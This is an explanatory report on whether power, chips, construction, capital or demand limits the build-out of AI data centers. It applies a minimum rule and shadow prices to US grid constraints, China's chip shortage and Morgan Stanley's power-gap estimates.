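# What limits the delivery of announced AI data-center capacity: power, chips, construction, capital or demand

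## From an announced data center to running compute

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. Accelerators, which are chips made for AI such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, do most of the computing. Operators stack them in cabinet-like racks. One standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in a data center that does no AI work, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside release the heat. Epoch AI looks for the chillers on satellite images to track sites whose owners disclose little.

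Data-center capacity is measured in watts. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would serve about a million American homes. A gigawatt figure may cover only the computing equipment (the IT load) or the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses, which is usually 20–50% more. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, SpaceX's campus in Memphis and the largest in operation, at 1,246 MW of IT power. *Data centers in the United States*, a commercial tracker from Cleanview that ranks campuses by the total power they can draw, lists it at 1,836 MW. Cleanview's November 2026 list has 129 American campuses planned at 1 GW or more, two of which have that much in operation.

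### The parties

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, involves at least three companies. Crusoe, a developer, is building the site, Oracle, a cloud company, owns the computers, and OpenAI, an AI lab, uses them. Other sites are built by a hyperscaler (a very large cloud and internet company such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta) for its own use, or involve a neocloud (a younger company such as CoreWeave or Nebius) that buys accelerators and rents them out. These projects also involve the utility that supplies electricity, the chipmaker, and lenders who fund whatever the owner does not pay from its own cash. The customer whose long-term contract pays for the site is called its offtaker.

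### The stages

The developer of a 1 GW campus secures land (875 acres at Abilene) and asks the local utility for power. The utility studies how the new load would affect its network, plans lines and substations, and signs an agreement with a delivery date. This process is called interconnection, and the wait from the first request to usable electricity is called the time to power. Public authorities issue zoning and building permits, as well as air-quality permits for the backup diesel generators and, at some sites, gas plants. The owner finds a customer and a lender. Builders raise the shell, then electricians and plumbers install transformers, switchgear and cooling, and the accelerators arrive. The utility or an on-site plant starts supplying power (energization), and engineers test the whole system under load (commissioning). The site has running compute, meaning installed accelerators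 that have power and are doing work, only after this testing.

The grid and shell durations below come from *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026), which takes its grid average from the property firm JLL. The fit-out time is the default Epoch AI uses to date a site's first operation, and the wait for chips comes from Epoch AI's separate analysis of lead times. The figures for land, permits and commissioning come from gentic.news's schedule for a first phase of 100 MW, which is a rough guide rather than a measurement.

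| Stage | Typical time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 6 months | First talks with the utility and customers |
| Power agreement and grid connection | 4 years on average in the US | Everything up to energization |
| Permits | 3–12 months for zoning or air quality; 6–24 for environmental review | One another, the grid study, some early construction |
| Financing and customer contract | No standard time | Permits and the grid study |
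| Shell | 18–24 months | Grid works, orders for chips and equipment |
| Electrical and cooling fit-out | 5 months from finished roof to first operation, racks and networking included | Shells of later buildings |
| Chip delivery | 6 months from order | Shell and fit-out |
| Energization | Set by the power agreement or the on-site plant | Work on later buildings |
| Commissioning | 4 months | Work on later buildings |

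Many of these steps overlap, so a project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which is far shorter than the sum of the column. On these averages, a developer who broke ground on the day it asked for grid power would have a finished building more than a year before the electricity came. There was almost no gap in 2022, when Lovely puts the wait for power at 12 to 18 months. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, a 100 MW connection now takes seven years. Developers respond by asking for power long before they build, or by generating their own, as at Abilene, where the plan was to start on natural gas and connect to the grid later. Large transformers take two to four years to get from most manufacturers, so developers also have to order them before the building exists.

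Estimates of construction time vary by source. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites typical build times of 12 to 18 months. Dylan Patel runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and data centers. In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, he says that a data center takes less than a year to build and that Amazon has done it in eight months. For whole campuses, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of site power, some of it projected. This range excludes the years a site may have spent waiting for a utility before construction, as well as projects that never started construction.

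A campus also opens in stages. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* put operating capacity at Abilene at 0.3 GW in April 2026, and by late November the site had reached 824 MW of IT power. A campus announced with a single completion date can therefore be both late and partly running.

Financing is the stage with no typical length, because it depends on the customer's credit. Patel says that most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts, and that suppliers refused to sign more for about four months because the company lacked the money, then signed once it had raised it. Builders seldom go ahead without a customer. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that customers had already committed to 88.9% of the capacity under construction in the Americas.

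### What a gigawatt costs, and who pays when it is late

Patel puts the cost of building a gigawatt of IT load at roughly $50 billion, including chips. Epoch estimated $44 billion on the same basis in November 2025, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. Its estimate was closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because some of that power doesn't go to servers. Other estimates vary widely. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) cites $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia, which sells the most expensive part and may have had later, higher-priced chips in mind.

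Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips* gives a 2026 figure of $11.3 million per megawatt of IT load, or $11.3 billion per gigawatt, for the building and its supporting systems alone. This is roughly consistent with Epoch's $14 billion, which covers more items. Subtracting either figure from Patel's total leaves less than $40 billion for chips, servers and networking. A site that generates its own power also needs a power plant. The interview puts combined-cycle gas turbines, the most efficient kind, at $1,500 per kilowatt and other options at up to $3,500, or $1.5–3.5 billion per gigawatt of generating capacity.

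Renting a gigawatt of IT load costs about $10–13 billion a year, according to Dwarkesh Patel; Dylan Patel, whom he was interviewing, used a figure of roughly $10 billion. Over a five-year contract, the rent comes to $50–65 billion, which equals or somewhat exceeds the cost of building the gigawatt, not counting running costs. In Epoch AI's model, owning and running 1 GW of IT load on grid power costs a hyperscaler $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The figure rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts only three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. The model's price and usage assumptions imply that electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total.

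A month's delay on a full gigawatt thus means $0.8–1.1 billion in lost rent. The owner of the computers bears most of that loss, and if the chips have already arrived, it also holds expensive hardware that earns nothing. Lovely warns that when a construction contract defines "completion" as a finished building, even one without power, both the owner and the contractor can face added costs if the power isn't ready.

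When a data center is late, the AI lab has to buy replacement compute at short notice. Patel reports that labs have signed contracts for Nvidia's older H100 chips at as much as $2.40 an hour, though an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to deploy. Lenders still have their claim on the borrower, but the rent that should repay them starts late. Utilities have begun to protect themselves with application fees, deposits and minimum bills. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, reports that these are becoming standard for large customers. The chipmaker is the least exposed to delays, as long as its customers pay on delivery.

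### Spending now, capacity later

Arnold (2026) estimates in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* that capital spending by the 14 largest listed data center operators will rise from a little less than $450 billion in 2025 to nearly $750 billion in 2026. Dividing the 2026 total by $50 billion per gigawatt, which gives 15 GW, is not a reliable way to estimate the capacity added that year, because companies paid for part of it in 2025 and much of the 2026 spending is for capacity that won't run until later. Patel gives the example of Google, where a large share of $180 billion in capital spending goes to deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029, construction of data centers for 2027, and down payments for power contracts.

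Epoch's lead-time analysis, written when the largest AI supercomputer drew about 300 MW, estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to this lag. A lab that spends less than $30 million on compute can rent it immediately. With up to $1 billion, it buys its own GPUs and waits about half a year. At $3 billion, it needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. At $10–30 billion, it needs a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years. At around $300 billion, the existing chip factories no longer suffice, and a new one takes four to five years to build.

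Epoch predicted that longer lead times would slow the growth of compute. Returns on AI are uncertain, so investors should prefer to build one step, look at the revenue and then pay for the next, and growth must slow as each step takes longer. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030. Epoch moved that date to about 2035 to account for the longer lead times, but said the effect could be half as strong.

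The predicted slowdown has not appeared yet. Patel estimates that OpenAI grew from 0.6 GW to 2 GW in 2025 and forecasts more than 6 GW in 2026. In Epoch's own data, the power of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The weak point in the slowdown forecast is probably its assumption that investors wait to see returns before committing more money. A company that pays deposits in 2026 for turbines arriving in 2029 commits money before it knows what its 2027 data centers will earn. The lead times look more reliable than the forecast built on them, and they explain why a shortage of chip factories takes much longer to fix than a shortage of buildings.

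### The gap in late 2026

One of two ways to estimate how much AI compute exists is to start from chip sales. Epoch AI multiplied the number of accelerators that the five largest makers sold from 2022 through 2025 by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. The result was about 30 GW worldwide, close to the peak demand of New York State. This total includes accelerators that have been sold but are still waiting for a powered building.

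The other way is to count sites. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database held 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW of total site power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that the database covered 44% of the world's AI compute in September, when it held 86 sites. The worldwide total is then perhaps double the 20.4 GW, if power is roughly proportional to compute.

Announced data-center capacity in the United States is about eight times the capacity in operation. In *US data centre developers prioritise existing project pipelines*, Connelly (2026) reports 331 GW of disclosed US capacity as of the first quarter of 2026. Connelly writes for Wood Mackenzie, a consultancy that sells the underlying data. The figure covers data centers of every kind, so the fair comparison is with all US data centers in operation, which total about 41 GW according to Data Centre Magazine's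 figures from June.

Much of the 331 GW was never likely to be built. A developer can announce a campus with little more than an option on land, and may ask several utilities to supply the same project. BloombergNEF found that Ohio Power's queue shrank from more than 30 GW to 13 GW when the utility required applicants to commit money. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that half of the proposed campuses above 100 MW will be built and only a quarter of their planned power will be used. Analysts disagree about how many of the serious projects are late, and SemiAnalysis thinks one widely quoted count of capacity under construction is off by multiples.

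Even so, Connelly classes 43% of the disclosed capacity, about 142 GW, as under active development, with developers already spending money on it. That is more than three times the capacity now operating in the country. How quickly it becomes running compute may depend on the grid, the supply of accelerators and memory, construction, capital, or doubt about whether anyone will pay for the compute.

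## What it means for a constraint to bind

An accelerator without electricity does no work, and a powered hall without accelerators does none either. Builders have to combine their inputs in roughly fixed proportions: 1 GW of chips needs 1 GW of powered buildings, the money to pay for both, and customers for the result. Under fixed proportions, output equals the smallest amount that any single input allows:

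running compute = min(chips, powered sites, finance, demand)

Each term is the number of gigawatts that the input could support if the others were unlimited. "Powered sites" covers both the building and its electricity, which a longer version of the rule would separate. The binding constraint is the input that would raise the amount of compute delivered if it alone increased. An input that does not bind usually has slack, meaning part of it goes unused.

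Suppose, using invented numbers, that in some year chipmakers can supply accelerators for 25 GW, utilities and builders can supply powered sites for 18 GW, investors will finance 22 GW, and customers would pay for 30 GW.

| Invented case (GW) | Chips | Powered sites | Finance | Demand | Delivered | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 18 | Power |
| 5 GW more chips | 30 | 18 | 22 | 30 | 18 | Power |
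| 5 GW more power | 25 | 23 | 22 | 30 | 22 | Finance |
| 5 GW more power and 5 GW more finance | 25 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 23 | Power |

Power limits the industry to 18 GW, so chips for another 5 GW add nothing. An extra 5 GW of power adds only 4 GW of running compute, because there is only enough money for 22 GW. Finance now binds, and 1 GW of powered sites stands empty. If investors then fund another 5 GW, delivered capacity rises by only 1 GW before power binds again. Forecasting the effect of fixing one shortage therefore requires knowing the capacity at which the next constraint binds.

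### Shadow prices

An input's shadow price is the value of one more unit of it. At the starting point, one more gigawatt of power yields one more gigawatt of running compute, so the shadow price of power, measured in gigawatts, is 1. The other three inputs have a shadow price of zero because adding a gigawatt of any of them yields no more running compute.

The term comes from linear programming, the mathematics of making the best use of limited resources. Every problem of this kind has a twin, called the dual, which puts a value on each resource. Here the original problem is to make delivered capacity D as large as possible while D stays at or below 25, 18, 22 and 30. The dual is to choose four prices, none of them negative and together adding up to at least 1, that make this sum as small as possible:

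25 × (price of chips) + 18 × (price of power) + 22 × (price of finance) + 30 × (price of demand)

The weighted sum is smallest when all the weight is on the smallest number. Power gets a weight of 1 and everything else gets zero, so the sum is 18, which equals the capacity delivered.

This pattern, in which leftover inputs have no value at the margin, is called complementary slackness. Under this rule, a resource can have a positive marginal value only if it is fully used (McCarl and Spreen 2020, *Duality in Linear Programming*). UC San Diego's *Linear Programming Notes VI* gives the example of a diet in which every food that contains vitamin C contains an equal amount of vitamin E, but the eater needs only half as much E as C. Anyone who gets enough C has more than enough E and would pay nothing for a vitamin E pill, even though vitamin E is essential. Similarly, a data center needs chips,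 but an extra chip is worth nothing while others are in storage for lack of power.

When two inputs tie, neither meets the definition of a binding constraint, and only raising both helps. If power rises to exactly 22 GW in the example, it ties with finance. One more gigawatt of either alone adds nothing, but losing a gigawatt of either reduces delivered capacity by the same amount. McCarl and Spreen work through a small problem with the same property, where raising a limit from 100 to 101 changes nothing and lowering it to 99 reduces the result by two. Near-ties are probably common in practice. A company that expects to have powered sites for 18 GW has little reason to order chips for 25, so planned quantities tend to converge, and large amounts of slack appear mostly when a forecast was wrong.

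The dollar shadow price of power depends on what the owner has already bought. If the chips are in storage, a gigawatt of power is worth most of the $10–13 billion a year that the compute rents for. If the chips haven't been ordered, the rent must also cover the $8.5 billion a year it costs to own and run the whole gigawatt, so the power is worth only about $1.5–4.5 billion a year more than the normal price of the site and its electricity.

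Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, turned shadow prices into a method for diagnosing what limits economic growth in developing countries. Governments there were working from long lists of recommended reforms. The paper argued that a government should instead find the constraint with the largest shadow price and work on that one first. In its account of the Dominican Republic, modest reforms set off about a decade of fast growth, but that growth raised the shadow prices of other constraints, such as weak institutions, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002.

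They also warned that a sensible reform can backfire if it targets the wrong constraint. Brazil had plenty of profitable projects but too little money to fund them, so a better business climate would have increased the demand for funds and mostly raised interest rates. Similarly, subsidizing chips when power is the binding constraint would probably bid up the price of powered sites.

### Four common confusions

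In the invented starting year, chips, powered sites and finance are all scarce, since each falls short of the 30 GW that customers want. A chipmaker, a utility and a banker could each truthfully say that demand exceeds supply, but only power binds. Rodrik, in *Diagnostics Before Prescription*, bases his whole method on the point that some constraints bind more than others. A supplier's order backlog shows that its product is scarce, but not that more of it would mean more running compute. Suppliers also have an incentive to blur this difference, because they can charge more for a product that looks like the bottleneck.

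A second mistake is to confuse what is short now with what will be short later. The owner of an empty powered hall cares about what is short this quarter, while a company deciding whether to build a chip factory cares about what will be short around 2030. They can name different constraints and both be right. A teaching calculator from a Stanford course on the economics of AI, which the course page calls a toy, mixes up the two questions by applying the minimum rule to growth rates. By default, it assumes that chip production grows at 45% a year, networking at 35%, memory bandwidth at 28% and energy at 15%, so energy comes out as the current bottleneck. But an input that grows slowly may start from a large surplus. If there were enough power for 40 GW of capacity, growing at 15% a year, and enough chips for 20 GW, growing at 45%, chips would bind for the first three years.

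The constraint on one company can also differ from the constraint on the industry. In an example where neither finance nor demand is a limit, two companies split the invented 25 GW of chips and 18 GW of powered sites. Company A has chips for 15 GW and sites for 6, and company B has chips for 10 GW and sites for 12. A runs 6 GW and reports a shortage of power, while B runs 10 GW and reports a shortage of chips. Together they run 16 GW, although the industry has enough chips and sites for 18. If A sells B 2 GW of chips, the total reaches 18 GW, and after that only more power can raise it. A company that gets more of an input may add nothing to the industry's total if it outbid a rival that would have used it.

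Finally, people use "power-limited" both for a company that cannot get power by a certain date at any price and for one that has to pay more for it. On Epoch AI's figures, doubling the price of electricity would add only about 7% to the yearly cost of owning and running a gigawatt of data-center capacity. A company that can pay this and still go ahead does not face a hard limit on power. The higher price instead affects finance and demand, because the project needs more money and its compute costs more. Epoch AI's December 2025 claim that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think is therefore compatible with power being expensive and hard to get. A hard limit can also become a question of price over time, since a turbine that no manufacturer can deliver by next spring may be on sale for 2029.

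### Where the minimum rule fails

Builders and AI companies can partly replace one input with another. Chinese developers prefer Western chips, but when those are hard to get they can train on weaker Chinese ones at extra cost, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Software can also stretch the supply of chips. Chinese companies have done this by processing more users' requests together and by using separate machines to read prompts and to write answers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. But substitution has limits, and SemiAnalysis also reports that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, in training a model. Where substitution is possible, several inputs can have positive shadow prices at once, so Hausmann and colleagues write about the "most binding" constraint, the one with the largest shadow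 price.

One shortage can also cause another. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 22 GW of finance in the example comes to $1.1 trillion. Suppose a shortage of chips raises the cost to $65 billion per gigawatt. The same money now pays for only 17 GW, which is less than the 18 GW of powered sites, so finance binds even though investors have not withdrawn any money. Developers surveyed that year would blame the capital markets, but cheaper chips would solve the problem. More power can also ease a shortage of finance, because a signed power agreement makes a project safer to lend to. Extra power may therefore add more capacity than the simple rule predicts.

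The rule also treats the industry as if it were in one place. A developer facing the long wait for power in Northern Virginia can build in Texas instead, unless the customer needs the computers to be near Washington. Local shortages become a national one only if the other markets run short too, so a figure for the worst market is weak evidence about the country as a whole.

### Tests for a binding constraint

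Analysts can't observe a shadow price directly, so they have to infer it. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) systematized the methods for this. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) draws on that work to list four signs that an input binds: its price is high, output rises when more of it becomes available, companies go to some trouble to get around the shortage, and companies that need little of it do better than those that need a lot.

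Such signs help distinguish Brazil from El Salvador. Both countries saved little, so a shortage of savings might have explained slow growth in either. Brazil paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30% in 1998 and had borrowed nearly as much as foreigners would lend. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had so much spare money that they lent it to companies in neighboring countries. When Salvadorans working abroad sent more money home, investment did not rise. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that low savings limited growth in Brazil but not in El Salvador.

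The most direct evidence that one input binds is an idle stock of the others. Chips in storage suggest that power or buildings bind, and empty powered halls suggest that chips do. But the stock may be idle because it is unsuitable. Santos and Hani point out that a country can have both unemployed graduates and a shortage of skills if its colleges teach badly. Similarly, an old hall that cannot cool current racks counts as empty powered space, but nobody can put new chips in it.

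Price premiums, such as high rents for GPUs, show that buyers are competing for an input. They are a poor signal for electricity because regulators set many of the prices. A utility's rate can stay flat while the wait in its queue grows by years, and Santos and Hani warn that subsidized tariffs and power cuts can make observed electricity prices meaningless. Falling prices can also mislead. Foreign lenders charged Brazil much less in 2005 than in 2002, mainly because it was borrowing less, according to Hausmann and colleagues.

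Where prices cannot rise, waiting times can indicate a shortage because queues grow instead. But speculative requests also lengthen queues, as they did in Ohio. And a long wait for one input may not delay a project if another input takes longer. If a developer orders a transformer with a two-year lead time at the start of a four-year wait for a grid connection, the transformer will arrive two years before the connection is ready.

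Builders sometimes pay to skip a queue, for example by installing their own power plant at a higher cost than grid electricity. This is better evidence of a binding constraint than a complaint, because they are spending their own money. But the premium they pay measures what the keenest buyers stand to gain, which may include beating a competitor to market, so it is a poor guide to what the same input would be worth to everyone else.

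Evidence of what happened when an input became more plentiful comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint. But other inputs usually change at the same time, and a weak response is easy to misread. If finance in the invented example had stood at 19 GW instead of 22, the extra 5 GW of power would have added only 1 GW of delivered capacity, and an analyst might have wrongly concluded that power had never been the binding constraint.

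### The United States and China

China is building power plants on a vast scale. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this as a way to narrow the gap with the United States in AI. Under the minimum rule, more power helps only to the extent that a lack of power is what holds China back.

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centers at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimate for Epoch AI that it has the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment and inferred the types of chip inside from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between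 sale and use.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's IT power in use at 170 MW, about 14% of Colossus 2's. Horinger does roughly half as much computing per watt as Colossus 2. Its main chip, the Huawei Ascend 910C, has 0.76 times the performance of an Nvidia H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 2.5 times. Epoch AI also assumes that only about 76% of the racks are full, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Empty racks in a region with plenty of energy are consistent with a chip shortage, although new halls take time to fill in any case.

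We cannot tell from one campus what limits a whole country, since Huawei may be spreading its chips over several sites. Two other Chinese data centers probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But the national evidence supports the same conclusion. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, project that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and they blame US export controls for limiting its ability to scale up. Weak demand does not explain the gap. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot make enough for customers at home. Chipmakers benefit from seeming to be in high demand, but Huawei's willingness to forgo foreign sales makes the reported shortage more credible.

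Huawei has also worked hard to get around the shortage. Most of its 910B and 910C chips contain silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Sanctions barred Huawei from buying this silicon, so it obtained about $500 million worth of wafers through another firm, Sophgo.

By these tests, chips bind in China and electricity is slack. The scarcest chip component is HBM, the stacked memory beside the processor. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch AI expects this to fall to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing per gigabyte of memory should widen from almost 3 times to 9 times. Epoch AI describes Huawei's constraint as shifting from memory toward the performance of each chip. In the minimum rule, performance determines how much compute each gigabyte or gigawatt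 yields and is not itself one of the quantities compared, so a country with weak chips can end up with little compute even when nothing is in short supply. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply for 2028, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Abundant power still helps China somewhat, because it makes inefficient chips less of a problem. It would matter much more if the supply of chips suddenly grew. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues against allowing such exports. Each H200 is rated at 700 watts, so with the overhead factor of 2.5 that Epoch AI uses for global capacity, three million would need about 5 GW of site power. China may easily find that much electricity,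 but construction could bind next, because earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation.

If power binds in the United States, which is still in dispute, the two countries resemble companies A and B. An additional accelerator would add compute in China, but in the United States it would have to wait for electricity. This difference helps explain why smuggling is profitable and why supporters of export controls expect them to work. Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting computing capacity abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud capacity they use at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A supply-side count in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts all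 the compute available to China, including rented Western capacity, at about 2.7 million. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington moved in November 2026 to block both smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

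## The case that grid power is the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity. It reports that hyperscalers cannot get enough power for the chips they already own. It also reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented mobile gas generators in Memphis because the wait for a grid connection was so long, even though they cost much more than grid power. Both are signs that power is limiting capacity. But "not enough power" can mean too little generation, too little firm capacity at peak hours, or too slow a connection, and each problem has a different remedy.

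### Three kinds of shortage

The United States can produce enough electricity over the year as a whole. Its grids are built for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so many plants stand idle the rest of the time. In Texas, 42% of capacity went unused for half of 2024, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

Firm capacity is what planners can count on in those few peak hours. They count only part of each plant's rated output, depending on how likely that type of plant is to be available then. PJM, the largest American grid, which runs from Chicago to New Jersey, counts nuclear plants at 95% of their rated output, coal at 84%, gas at 78%, onshore wind at 34% and solar at 13%. At these rates, replacing 1 GW of retired coal takes about 6.5 GW of new solar. CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country and found that although rated capacity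 had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, firm capacity had stagnated and may have fallen. Few people noticed because demand was flat too.

A grid's room for new customers is its firm capacity minus peak demand and a required reserve. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, calculated this for each American region and found that it was close to zero and would turn negative by 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying model. They expect the country to add about 15 GW of firm capacity a year, for all users, against 21 GW of new data centers in 2026 alone. PJM's auction for 2027–28 secured a reserve of 14.4%, below its 20% target, leaving it 6.5 GW short.

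A shortfall of this kind does not physically stop a utility from connecting a data center. PJM sets its reserve so that it should run short of power about once in ten years, and a regulator that accepted more risk could let utilities connect more customers. Still, buyers are paying for firm capacity as if it were scarce, and its price is a better sign of a shortage than most other electricity prices. Electricity suppliers in PJM paid $14.7 billion for capacity at the 2025 auction, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier.

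A site can also lack power because the grid cannot deliver it there, a problem that building more power plants elsewhere would not solve. S&P Global points out that a new data center may be unable to use spare generation if the local lines cannot carry it. Oracle's 1.3 GW Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin may not have full power until October 2028, or spring 2029 at worst, because the approval process for its transmission line started over. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe utilities that promise to supply a load such as 500 MW in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers, breakers or network upgrades will not be ready.

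### How a data center joins the grid

A developer tells the utility where the site is, how much power it will draw and when. Engineers add this load to a computer model of the grid at peak demand and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They then estimate the cost of the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. If it does, the engineers design the physical connection and provide a second cost estimate, after which the developer can still withdraw. If it stays, it signs an interconnection agreement and the utility starts building.

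The best statistics on waiting times are for power plants, which go through a separate queue from data centers with much the same steps. The median power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress. These waits affect data centers indirectly, because a region short of firm capacity has to connect new plants before it can safely take on large new customers. Writers on AI sometimes quote the figures as if they were about data centers. *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centers wait five to seven years in some regions.

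Queues grow because developers pay little to join and are worse off at the back. Grid operators have traditionally studied requests in order of arrival for almost no fee, so a developer who doesn't know what a connection will cost can ask in several places and keep the cheapest. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests made since 2000. Each withdrawal can force engineers to redo their studies of later requests, which assumed that the departing project would pay for certain upgrades. One 242 MW wind farm's share of upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it was running. Longer waits and less predictable bills then give developers more reason to file speculative requests.

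Most operators now study projects in groups, so one withdrawal does less damage. Many also ask for deposits and proof of control over the land. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, arguing that developers know better than officials which projects are likely to be built.

However, a faster queue may not produce many more power plants. In PJM, plants totaling about 57 GW have finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. Since 2020, plants totaling about 24 GW were canceled after signing, mostly because of problems with permits, supply chains or financing. Gas turbines take three to four years to arrive, so a gas plant ordered in 2026 will probably not be running in 2028, even if its connection is approved immediately.

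### Morgan Stanley's shortfall

The most quoted number in this debate comes from Stephen Byrd's team at Morgan Stanley. The bank recommends shares in companies that would profit from a power shortage, and it also arranges financing for the energy industry. Its November 2025 estimate, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Behind the AI Boom* (2025), was a short sum for the United States through 2028:

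69 GW needed − 10 GW in data centers already under construction − 15 GW available from the existing grid = 44 GW short

The bank listed ways to get power without the usual wait for a new connection. Gas turbines could supply 15–20 GW, fuel cells from Bloom Energy 5–8 GW, deals with existing nuclear plants 5–15 GW, and converted bitcoin mines 10–15 GW. These additions would cut the gap to about 13 GW, which *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025) expresses as a share of the total.

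The 13 GW shortage seems to be the pessimistic end of a range. *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), a newsletter article about the bank's client workbook, reports that by June the bank had given nuclear a 75% probability and each of the other workarounds 90%. The workarounds remove 31 GW from the shortage and leave 13 GW if these probabilities are applied to the low ends of the November ranges. They remove 50 GW at the high ends, which would turn the shortage into a small surplus.

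Morgan Stanley has revised the estimate several times. *Morgan Stanley names key winners amid growing AI power gap* (2025) reported the December increase, which followed higher forecasts of Nvidia's sales. Of the later figures, February's come from the bank's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026), March's from Fortune (2026), June's from Waggs and August's from Lichtenberg. The October figures come from Li (李, 2026), *ASIC、存储和光模块等组件的“尾部风险”*, a Chinese report on the bank's research.

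| Published | Period | Power needed (GW) | Gap before workarounds (GW) | Gap after workarounds (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Through 2028 | 69 | 44 | About 13 |
| December 2025 | 2025–28 | Not given | 47 | Not given |
| February 2026 | Through 2028 | 74 | About 49 | Not given |
| March 2026 | Through 2028 | Not given | Not given | 9–18 |
| June 2026 | 2026–28 | 67.6 | 37.7 | 1–11 |
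| August 2026 | 2026–28 | Not given | 38 | Not given |
| October 2026 | 2026–28 | About 94 (implied) | At least 57 (implied) | 32 |

The October gap of 32 GW is what remains after workarounds, and it equals 34% of what developers need. Li calls it a net gap, and EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) confirms that it already counts possible supply from gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants. The shortage has more than doubled from the comparable earlier figure of 13 GW. Comparing it with the 44 GW of November 2025 would wrongly suggest that the shortage had eased.

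Dividing 32 GW by 34% gives a total need of about 94 GW. Adding the 19 GW of on-site gas and 6 GW of fuel cells in the bank's base case to the 32 GW gives a gap of at least 57 GW before workarounds. Between June and October, the gap after workarounds grew by at least 21 GW, while the implied need grew by about 26 GW. On these figures, the gap grew because the bank expected more chips, not because it had become more pessimistic about the grid.

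### Testing the estimate

The June workbook estimated power demand from expected chip sales. Analysts took the number of accelerators they expected each year, divided by eight to get the number of servers, and multiplied by each server's maximum rated power, such as 11,787 watts for an Nvidia Blackwell server. They added 10% for storage, then an allowance for cooling, and assigned 60% of the world total to the United States. This method compares chips with powered sites, as the minimum rule requires, but it assumes that chipmakers can make all those chips and that customers can pay for them.

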